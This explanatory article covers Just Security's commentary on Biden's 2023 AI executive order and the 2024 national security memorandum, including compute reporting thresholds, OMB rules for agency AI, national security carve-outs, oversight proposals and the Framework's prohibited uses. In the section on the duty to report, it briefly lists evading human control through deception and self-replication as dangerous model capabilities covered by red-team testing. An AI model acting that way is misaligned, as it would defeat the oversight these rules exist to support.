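# Just Security on Biden's AI executive order and AI National Security Memorandum, 2023 to 2024

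## What the October 2023 executive order required

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which instructed US federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government, several departments to address discrimination by automated systems, and agencies to meet new rules for the AI they used themselves. Biden dealt with military and intelligence AI separately, in National Security Memorandum 25 of 24 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

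Just Security, an online journal of law and national security policy, covered both documents in roundups and articles by outside experts, who wrote as individuals and often disagreed. Its first roundup on the order, *Experts React* (2023), came out a week after the signing. Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern School of Business, wrote that a president can instruct agencies, but a successor can reverse the instructions, which also lack the economy-wide reach and enforcement power of a statute. Bishop Garrison, of George Mason University's National Security Institute, added that a president is in the strongest position to enforce federal law when acting in line with Congress, which had passed no comprehensive law on AI. The order's text, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reflects these limits.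 Agencies had to carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress had appropriated, and it gave nobody a right to sue over a breach. Independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell outside its definition of an agency, so Biden could only "encourage" them to act.

### The duty to report

Section 4.2 affected private companies most directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), useful in many contexts, and capable of high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons,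 automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The definition also covered models that could easily be modified to do these things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

The company had to describe its current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which anyone with a copy can run), how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, the company had to report the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run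 none had no results to report. Section 4.2 gave the government information but no power to block a training run or a release.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", and this use of the act soon drew objections. A related provision on cloud computing relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under this provision, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train large models that could be used in cyber attacks.

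### The compute thresholds

The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models and clusters fell under the duty, and to update the technical conditions regularly. Until then the order supplied interim figures:

- for a general model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
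- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data centre and networking of over 100 gigabits per second between them.

The interim test for models was based on the amount of computation used in training rather than the dangerous capabilities described in the definition. This made the test easy to apply, because a developer can estimate computation before training starts but can't test a model's capabilities until it exists.

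A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 50% utilisation, meaning the machines achieve half their theoretical maximum speed, the same run would take about 23 days. It would take about 29 days at 40% and about 46 at 25%. At full speed, the cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, less than 17 minutes.

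The order needed a threshold for models as well as one for hardware because a cluster too small to be reported could still have trained a model with 10^26 operations. A cluster with half the threshold capacity, running at 40% utilisation, could have done so in about 58 days.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning these interim terms into a standing regulation, the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the draft kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters but raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second, so it would have covered fewer clusters. Companies would have had to notify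 the bureau every quarter of their plans for the following six months, and then answer its questions. The proposal again relied on the Defense Production Act, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe.

The department appears never to have made the rule final. In mid-November 2024, the policy database AGORA still listed the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. Two months later the executive order had been revoked, and a new order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order.

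Evidence on the threshold of 10^26 operations came in December 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the figure. The count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, according to a company clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded the threshold, since the claim covered only "most" of the models.

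On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory cut-off based only on 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, since much recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. It also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the 10^26 threshold would cover more of their models than its own, but the competitors keep their figures secret.

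These are strong objections to 10^26 as a permanent threshold, but weaker objections to the order itself, which made the figure interim and required the Commerce Department to keep revising it. If nobody had revised it, a developer in Anthropic's position could have released a frontier model in 2026 without having to give the government any red-team results for it. The developer would still have had to report any sufficiently large computing clusters, but those reports cover a cluster's location and capacity, not what a model can do.

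### Civil rights

Section 7 covered people affected by AI decisions and relied mainly on existing laws. In criminal justice, the Attorney General had to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days and report to the President within a year on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to recommend best practices for law enforcement, including limits on the use of AI.

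The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use to run its public benefit programmes. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Department of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for its programmes. The housing department had to explain how tenant screening can break fair housing and credit reporting law, for instance through its use of eviction or criminal records, and how the law applies to housing advertisements that algorithms deliver. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.

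Nearly all of this was advice, planning and reporting. A landlord using a biased screening tool was subject to the same statutes as before, but with clearer official guidance on how they applied.

### The government's own AI

Federal agencies faced firmer obligations, because a president can give them direct orders. Section 10.1 gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to write rules for agencies' use of AI. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023 and took public comments until 5 December, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed.

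The guidance defined two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI covered systems such as those that control power grids or move vehicles. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. OMB attached a long list of uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including facial recognition and the prediction of offenders by law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration and asylum cases, emotion detection, tenant screening, hiring and firing, and decisions on eligibility for benefits.

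The guidance listed flagging fraudulent benefit claims among the uses of AI it presumed to be rights-impacting. An agency's Chief AI Officer, a post the guidance required, could rebut that presumption only with a documented risk assessment of the particular system. Otherwise the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, test the system in realistic conditions, and submit the results to reviewers who had not helped build it. It also had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups and consult people it might affect. After deployment, the agency had to monitor the system, repeat a human review at least yearly, tell claimants when the AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. Agencies usually had to let people opt out of rights-impacting AI, but OMB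 exempted systems used solely to detect fraud.

An agency that could not meet these minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system. OMB could grant a single extension of up to a year, and a Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish summaries so far as law and policy allowed. Under President Trump, OMB replaced the guidance in 2025, but the new memorandum, which AGORA reproduces as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also sets minimum practices, which apply to "high-impact AI".

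### The national security exemption

None of these safeguards applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, a term the order defined by reference to a federal information security statute. In Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice summarised the definition as covering information systems that involve intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to weapons, along with systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. She added that other statutes or executive orders can bring further systems under similar protection. Both Patel and Garrison criticised the exemption.

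On its face, the exemption applied to national security systems and not to whole agencies, so the guidance still covered a Defense Department tool that was not part of such a system. OMB exempted more than the order's exemption clause required. It exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, only encouraging them to comply, and asked the Defense Department for aggregate figures instead of a list of individual AI uses. The order's privacy section had a looser exception, which was not tied to any particular kind of system. It told OMB to identify the personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers, except when they use it "for the purposes of national security".

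Section 4.8 ordered a separate memorandum to fill the gap. The national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a draft to the President. The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems and AI for military and intelligence purposes more generally. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI and direct specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. In the meantime, OMB noted, older policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, still governed national security systems. Biden signed the memorandum three months after the drafting deadline.

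## Reactions to the order and the dispute over its national security exemption, 2023 to 2024

Justin Hendrix, the editor of the online journal Tech Policy Press, published *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* in Just Security on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Hendrix acknowledged that the order assigned work to nearly every federal department, but he thought it could be read "primarily as a national security order" because it gave important new responsibilities to the secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and State and to the Director of National Intelligence.

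The Department of Homeland Security had perhaps the longest list of tasks. It had to assess how AI could expose critical infrastructure to failures and attacks, write safety guidelines for owners and operators, and set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the subject. It also had to report to the President on the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to work out how to stress-test the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It was to run a pilot project with the Pentagon using AI to find and fix security vulnerabilities. Other tasks included easing immigration for AI experts and investigating the theft of intellectual property.

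Hendrix doubted that the department's record suited it to this role. The Brennan Center had just reported that the department's automated systems for immigration and customs enforcement lacked transparency, and reports earlier that year had described a department app whose facial recognition failed for Black users. He suggested that the department might have to improve its own conduct before it could reliably lead others. Unlike most of the new tasks, these doubts concerned risks from the government's own AI rather than other people's.

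### The November 2023 roundup

Hendrix was also one of the five contributors to the Just Security roundup. Its introduction mentions the duty to report on large models, but none of the five analysed the compute thresholds.

Barrett liked much of the order. He hoped it meant that Washington would not repeat its mistake with social media, when legislators accepted the industry's account of itself and largely ignored privacy violations, misinformation and harm to children. But he thought the order addressed almost every imaginable risk without ranking them. He wanted action first on present harms, such as deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud, and argued that rules for these would also be a starting point for handling more ominous dangers if they ever arose. Since a later president could reverse the order, he also urged the White House to revive bills on online privacy, platform transparency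 and antitrust.

To help counter deepfakes, the order directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking and authenticating AI-generated content. Hendrix considered this too optimistic, writing that watermarks, detectors and similar tools "are never going to be reliable solutions at scale". Julie Owono, executive director of the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières and a member of Meta's Oversight Board, was more hopeful that the order could push companies to innovate in an area where they had struggled. But she thought civil society groups and academics, who had helped the administration identify the risks, deserved a bigger role in developing the solutions.

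Garrison feared that the new Chief AI Officers would add a layer of bureaucracy and provoke disputes over jurisdiction, since existing offices could already oversee AI programmes. He also argued that the administration should have released its guidance for national security agencies alongside the domestic guidance or before it, with only the most sensitive parts redacted. The delay came as the Pentagon was racing to build swarms of autonomous drones, and it gave the impression that security needs might outweigh the rights concerns the White House had voiced.

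Patel objected to the exemption itself. She judged OMB's safeguards for other federal AI "fairly robust". She argued that the order could at least have applied its principles to intelligence and security work, even if the detailed rules had to differ. She also called on the government to urgently clarify the exemption's scope, because the statutory definition did not list every system that might qualify.

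### The charge of executive overreach

Republicans in Congress had the opposite complaint, that Biden had gone too far, especially in his demands on private companies. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the issue on 21 March 2024, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chair, called the use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general arguing that the act lets the government promote production, but not act as gatekeeper to a new technology.

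Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, set out the legal argument in most detail. He said the act deals with threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defence and disaster recovery need. He saw no such threat, because the United States led the world in AI, and he argued that a duty to report would not increase supply even if there were one. He also said the act did not let a president skip ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

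He also objected to the thresholds on practical grounds, predicting that some companies would keep their models artificially small to avoid reporting. Trump revoked the order before there was much chance to test this prediction. Mace worried about the security of the reports, because hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. She quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the reports could become a target list for foreign spies. The risk was real because companies had to disclose where their large clusters were and how they protected their model weights.

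Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that when one branch of government fails to act, it "creates a vacuum that almost demands the others act". He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, likewise attributed the use of the Defense Production Act to a lack of legislation.

Geller and Melendi made a similar argument in Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction*. They wrote that, partisan rhetoric aside, everyone at the hearing agreed that Congress had failed to regulate AI. Dozens of bills had produced no AI law, which put pressure on the White House and the states to act. Connecticut, Louisiana and Texas had set up bodies to study AI, and California had passed a law to track the systems its agencies used. Geller and Melendi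 feared that a patchwork of state laws would leave millions of people unprotected and subject companies to varying standards.

The transcript shows less agreement than they described. Mace defended Congress's caution as a deliberate choice. William Timmons, a Republican who did want Congress to legislate, said its slowness did not give the President the right to legislate instead. Eric Burlison called the order "an authoritarian move", which the article misprinted as "an authoritative move".

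Congress's inaction helps explain why Biden acted alone, but it could not broaden the meaning of a 1950 statute. At the hearing, neither Connolly nor Turner Lee argued that the text of the act covered the reporting duty. The two sides were closer on rules for the government's own AI. Chilson called some of that work "productive and appropriate" and said the order could have concentrated on protecting civil rights from government misuse of the technology. The national security exemption weakened those protections.

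### One baseline for all agencies

Patel and Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Security Project, pursued the issue of the exemption together. Both spoke on 6 December 2023 at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with experts. Most of the technology executives and former officials there wanted security agencies to adopt AI quickly.

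In her written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Patel (2023) explained that several exclusions reinforced one another. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 already exempted the intelligence agencies and excused the Pentagon from keeping an inventory of its AI uses. The order kept those exclusions and added one for national security systems. OMB's draft guidance repeated them and also let agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement and security information from their public inventories. As a result, Patel wrote, an agency did not have to list even a programme it had already described in testimony to Congress.

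Two weeks later, in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, Patel and Toomey called this a "two-tiered approach" and proposed that security agencies follow the same basic safeguards as the rest of the government. Any exception would have to be narrow, public and justified by a specific need.

Their examples came mainly from Homeland Security and the FBI. Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny. Toomey (2023) added in his submission to the forum, *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, that the system could lead to long detentions at the border and unexplained visa denials, and that the public had no data on its reliability. In 2020 the department's intelligence arm used social media monitoring tools to compile dossiers on protesters and journalists. In 2017 the department's inspector general had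 criticised five social media monitoring pilots because they did not measure whether they worked.

According to Patel's statement to the forum, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the FBI had tested how often its facial recognition system found a person who was in the database, but not how often it returned the wrong person. The bureau reasoned that the system generated only leads and so could not produce false positives. Yet a search could return up to 50 candidates, most of whom had to be the wrong person, and an agent had to choose among them. In 2023 the office found that almost none of the agents using Clearview AI, a commercial service built on photographs scraped from the internet, had been trained in it.

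These cases strongly support testing, but they differ in how clearly the exemption applied. Homeland Security's intelligence arm belongs to the intelligence community, which OMB exempted as a whole. The Automated Targeting System would have been exempt as a national security system only if the department classed it as one, and Patel and Toomey cited no public decision either way. The FBI does both criminal and intelligence work, so the same face-matching tool could plausibly be either exempt or covered.

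### Transparency

Patel and Toomey addressed that uncertainty in Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* on 4 April 2024, a week after OMB issued its final guidance with the exemption in place. They asked the officials drafting the memorandum to publish criteria for what counted as a national security system, with examples from the FBI and Homeland Security, whose work spans security, policing and immigration.

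Each agency would list the AI systems it placed in this category and document its reasons. OMB would review the unclassified entries, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would review the classified intelligence systems, and the Pentagon would review the classified military systems. Any system that failed to meet the criteria would return to the ordinary OMB rules. The lists would also record whether an agency used a listed system for purposes other than national security, such as immigration.

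For unclassified systems, Patel and Toomey wanted agencies to publish their inventories, impact assessments, effectiveness studies and legal memoranda. For classified systems, officials would have to review the same documents for declassification and write a public summary of any that redaction would make unintelligible. Agencies would also report every year on error rates and the scale of each system's effects on people in the United States.

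Patel and Toomey had a precedent for disclosure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government surveillance in secret. The law requires officials to consider the court's significant opinions for declassification, and the published versions have described surveillance programmes and the government's breaches of the rules. This shows that agencies can disclose more than they usually admit they can. But it supports releasing legal rules more than technical details. They also wanted the annual reports to cover a system's data inputs and thresholds, and disclosing those could help people evade the system.

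Existing disclosures had obvious gaps. For instance, the FBI used AI to process and score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system did not mention AI.

### An oversight body modelled on PCLOB

Outsiders can examine what is published, but classified systems also need a reviewer with access to classified information. In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security on 26 April 2024, Patel and Toomey proposed that Congress either expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) or create a similar body.

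PCLOB is an independent agency within the executive branch. Its founding statute, reproduced in PCLOB's *42 USC 2000ee* (2024), provides for a full-time chair and four other members, all appointed by the President with the Senate's consent for six-year terms. No more than three members may belong to the same party, and three make a quorum. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes, advises agencies on new policies and reports to Congress at least twice a year, in unclassified form as far as possible. It can see classified records and interview officials. To obtain documents from a private company, it must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain a refusal, and must tell Congress about any refusal.

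Patel and Toomey credited the board with informing the public about programmes such as the National Security Agency's bulk collection of call records, but they thought it was too small to oversee AI. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its 2023 budget was $12.3 million, while federal counterterrorism spending was an estimated $175 billion in 2018. Homeland Security's inspector general alone had a budget of $214.9 million. All members except the chair worked part-time, and vacancies had often left the board without a quorum. It had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes since its creation.

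The board's mandate was also too narrow, because it covered only action against terrorism. Patel and Toomey said that counterintelligence programmes that targeted Chinese Americans, for example, could fall outside it. More money alone would not solve this, since Congress had written the limit into the statute.

The body they designed would cover all AI in national security systems and have an explicit duty to protect civil rights. It would follow each system from the decision to use it through later audits and changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. All members would work full-time, and the required expertise would include computer science and machine learning. A committee of outside technical experts would advise them, and higher salaries would help recruit specialists. Investigators would have access to training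 data, test results and the models themselves. A senior official in each agency would have to notify the body of every existing or proposed system, so the body would not have to find them itself.

This would have fixed many of PCLOB's practical problems, but the new body could still only make recommendations. A president could also weaken it by leaving seats empty. If Congress copied PCLOB's statute closely, the body would have no right to information about covert action, however much AI those operations used. Patel and Toomey themselves wrote that such a board could not replace notice and remedies for the individuals affected.

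### The double black box

*The Double Black Box*, which Ashley Deeks published in Just Security in August 2024, broadened the argument from individual rights to the government's most consequential security decisions. It previewed a book of the same name. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had been deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*.

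She argued that national security decisions already take place in a black box. Officials classify the facts, courts largely defer to them, and Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to keep up. AI adds a second black box, because its users, and often its programmers, cannot see how a system arrived at a recommendation. As a result, outsiders struggle to check the decisions, and even the officials who make them may not fully understand them.

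AI makes ordinary questions of oversight harder to answer. To know whether an operation was lawful, an overseer must also find out whether the AI tool complied with the law. An overseer judging whether a policy was wise needs some idea of how good the tool's predictions were. When something goes wrong, responsibility may be spread among the people who built, approved and used the tool. Deeks mentioned the Pentagon's use of computer vision to find potential targets in thousands of hours of drone footage. She also warned that clashes between different countries' autonomous cyber tools could escalate into an armed conflict that no human had decided to start.

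Declassification addresses only government secrecy, since a published document cannot explain a model that its developers do not understand. Testing helps with that second problem because an evaluator can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. This makes the error rates that Patel and Toomey wanted more useful than most of the other documentation.

Deeks suggested that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. If Congress could not agree on one, it should at least require the executive to report on its use of such AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations and the use of military force. She also suggested a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff. She thought foreign allies and technology companies might also restrain the government, because it needs their cooperation.

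In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the finished book, Patel (2025) agreed with the diagnosis but questioned some of the remedies. Existing reports to Congress deal with identifiable events, such as a covert operation or a deployment of troops. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, so Congress would have to define which outputs count as events. Patel also doubted that companies would act as a check while they were pressing the government to buy more AI. But she welcomed the book's suggestion of an expert oversight board, possibly modelled on PCLOB.

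Deeks's other main proposal was that the executive, whether or not Congress acted, create an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI tools, similar to those that Presidents Obama and Biden had established for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. Government lawyers would join early enough to question whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, and what data to train it on. The process would expose a tool to criticism from outside the agency that wanted it, although every reviewer would still work for the President.

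## The October 2024 memorandum and its prohibited uses

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden set three aims. The United States was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, have its security agencies use powerful AI with appropriate safeguards, and continue building a system of international AI governance with its allies and partners.

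Most of the memorandum set tasks to further these aims. White House officials had to look for ways to speed up visas for people working on sensitive technologies and permits for data centres and their power supply. The AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models (among the most capable general-purpose systems) before their release, provided the developers cooperated. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyber attacks. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to set up a working group on buying AI, and the State Department had to write a strategy for promoting international norms.

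A classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including ways to counter adversaries' use of AI. It also gave agencies further tasks and required them to report on these to the President every year. Outside experts could comment only on the unclassified text.

### A Framework that officials could amend

The detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI were in the Framework, which the White House published on the same day. It kept the Framework separate from the memorandum partly so that the rules would be easier to amend, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, could change the Framework without a new presidential memorandum.

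Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House science official, approved of this in the roundup that Just Security published just after the release, because he thought it would let the rules adapt as the technology and its uses changed. But the committee could also weaken the rules. The memorandum required the Framework and any successor to prohibit some activities and set minimum practices for high-impact uses, but it left the committee to decide which activities to prohibit. Department heads could add items to the lists for their own agencies, but the text did not let them remove any.

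Allen and Goldston pointed out that the memorandum mostly dealt with frontier models, while the Framework applied to all AI in national security systems. The Framework was therefore more important for Patel and Toomey's concerns, because the tools that had worried them, such as face matching and the scoring of travellers, mostly used older kinds of AI.

### The nine prohibited uses

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" to:

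- profile, target or track people's activities "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights, such as free expression and assembly;
- "unlawfully" suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- "unlawfully" disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
- detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about them, "except for a lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
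- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity "relying solely on biometrics data";
- estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike "without" rigorous testing and oversight by the trained staff responsible for the estimates;
- adjudicate or make a "final determination" of someone's immigration classification, including asylum, or their admission to the country;
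- produce and circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs "without sufficient warnings" to the reader;
- remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The bans on unlawful discrimination and unlawful burdens on speech added little to existing law. The items on casualty estimates and intelligence analysis only set conditions. An agency could use AI to estimate casualties if it tested the system and supervised it properly, and could use it for intelligence analysis if it labelled the report. In immigration cases, AI could assess the evidence and recommend an answer if an official made the decision.

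The nuclear ban came closest to being absolute. It covered steps critical to informing the President and the launch itself, but it allowed AI to assist the people involved. Allen and Goldston thought American and Chinese officials had probably discussed this subject at their May 2024 meeting on AI safety in Geneva, and that the ban might support further diplomacy.

The opening words about intent narrowed the whole list. If faulty data led a system to unintentionally disadvantage one ethnic group, the ban on discrimination would not apply. The agency would instead have to address the problem under the safeguards for high-impact uses. Autonomous weapons were not on the list because the Framework left them to the Pentagon's existing directive.

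### The word "solely"

Patel and Toomey both criticised the prohibitions as too narrow, using the first item as their example. Patel wrote that agencies "can typically point to some factor in addition to speech" as their reason for targeting someone. Toomey said that Homeland Security and the FBI had long got round such restrictions by citing some other basis, "however vague or unfounded".

If an agency wants to use software to monitor people's online accounts only because they criticised a border policy, the ban applies. But if the agency also has an unchecked, anonymous tip that some of these critics are planning vandalism, it can say that it is not targeting them "based solely on" their speech, and the ban no longer applies. The tip does not have to be true, or strong enough to justify monitoring by itself. The agency might even ignore similar tips about people who had never criticised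 the policy, in which case speech would still determine whom it monitored.

The drafters could have closed most of this gap by banning agencies from targeting anyone they would have left alone but for that person's speech, or by banning targeting in which speech was "a principal basis", the phrase the Framework used to define high-impact uses. They had some reason for caution, because investigators may legitimately consider what a suspect has written, and a ban on any use of protected speech would prevent that. But neither alternative would have banned every use of protected speech.

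The word "solely" created a similar gap in the ban on inferring personal traits from biometric data. A system that guessed someone's religion from a photograph alone would break the rule as worded, but one that also used the person's surname would not. The exception for a "lawful and justified reason" to infer emotions was even vaguer, since the Framework gave only one example.

These gaps did not make the conduct legal, because the First Amendment and the separate ban on unlawfully burdening speech still applied. But the Framework created no rights that a person could enforce in court, so in practice the agency would usually judge its own reasons.

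A group of experts convened by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, also found some of the prohibitions "narrowly drafted", according to DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. Patel and Toomey were both members of the group, so its finding is not independent support for the criticism.

Venkatasubramanian saw the same qualifications but was more positive. He was encouraged "to see even the idea of prohibited use cases", especially the inclusion of emotion detection. His expectations had been low, since the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he co-wrote, had made an exception for national security. He thought the new documents protected people more than the law strictly required. He said they "kind of, maybe" placed meaningful limits on security agencies, because it was too early to know whether the exceptions would be rare cases or enormous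 loopholes.

A comparison with the civilian rules supports him. The law firm Covington noted in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the OMB guidance contained no categorical prohibitions. Security agencies, which had been exempt from most of the earlier rules, now had a list of banned uses that other agencies did not. But Patel and Toomey were right that the list would stop little. An agency that wanted to monitor critics could have complied with the first ban while hardly changing its plans.

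### High-impact uses and their safeguards

Patel found the rules for high-impact uses "more interesting" than the bans. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could seriously endanger security, safety, privacy, people's rights and liberties, democratic values or international norms. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

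The Framework also presumed certain activities to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These included identifying or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and determining immigration status. They also included work on sensitive biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that could rewrite its own code without human oversight.

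The presumption covered every use on OMB's own list, including facial recognition and social media monitoring by law enforcement, if the use took place in the United States, affected Americans or related to immigration. This partly made up for the weak ban on targeting speech. An agency with a second reason for monitoring critics of a border policy could avoid the ban, but its monitoring software would still be on the high-impact list. Foreigners abroad had less protection, because the presumption based on OMB's list did not cover them and an agency would have to apply the general definition itself.

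Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to put the minimum safeguards in place. Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess the system's purpose, expected benefits, likely failures and data, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, train operators, guard against overreliance, and make particular people accountable for decisions. After deployment, the agency had to continue monitoring and human reviews. A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices.

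The safeguards addressed several of the failures Patel had described, such as the FBI's incomplete testing of face matching and its lack of training for agents who used Clearview AI. If such a tool was part of a national security system, the Framework would have required realistic testing and training, but none of the nine bans would have affected it.

Patel thought that the safeguards broadly resembled OMB's, with a "welcome addition" on assessing the quality of data. In fact the OMB guidance already had that requirement, in similar and slightly stricter terms. The Framework was softer in other places too:

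- OMB required an independent evaluation of each system, but the Framework required one only "to the extent practicable".
- OMB required a human review at least once a year, but the Framework left agencies to choose "appropriate intervals".
- OMB told agencies to stop using AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, consistent with applicable law. The Framework told them to identify and mitigate the causes of bias, without a specific instruction to stop.

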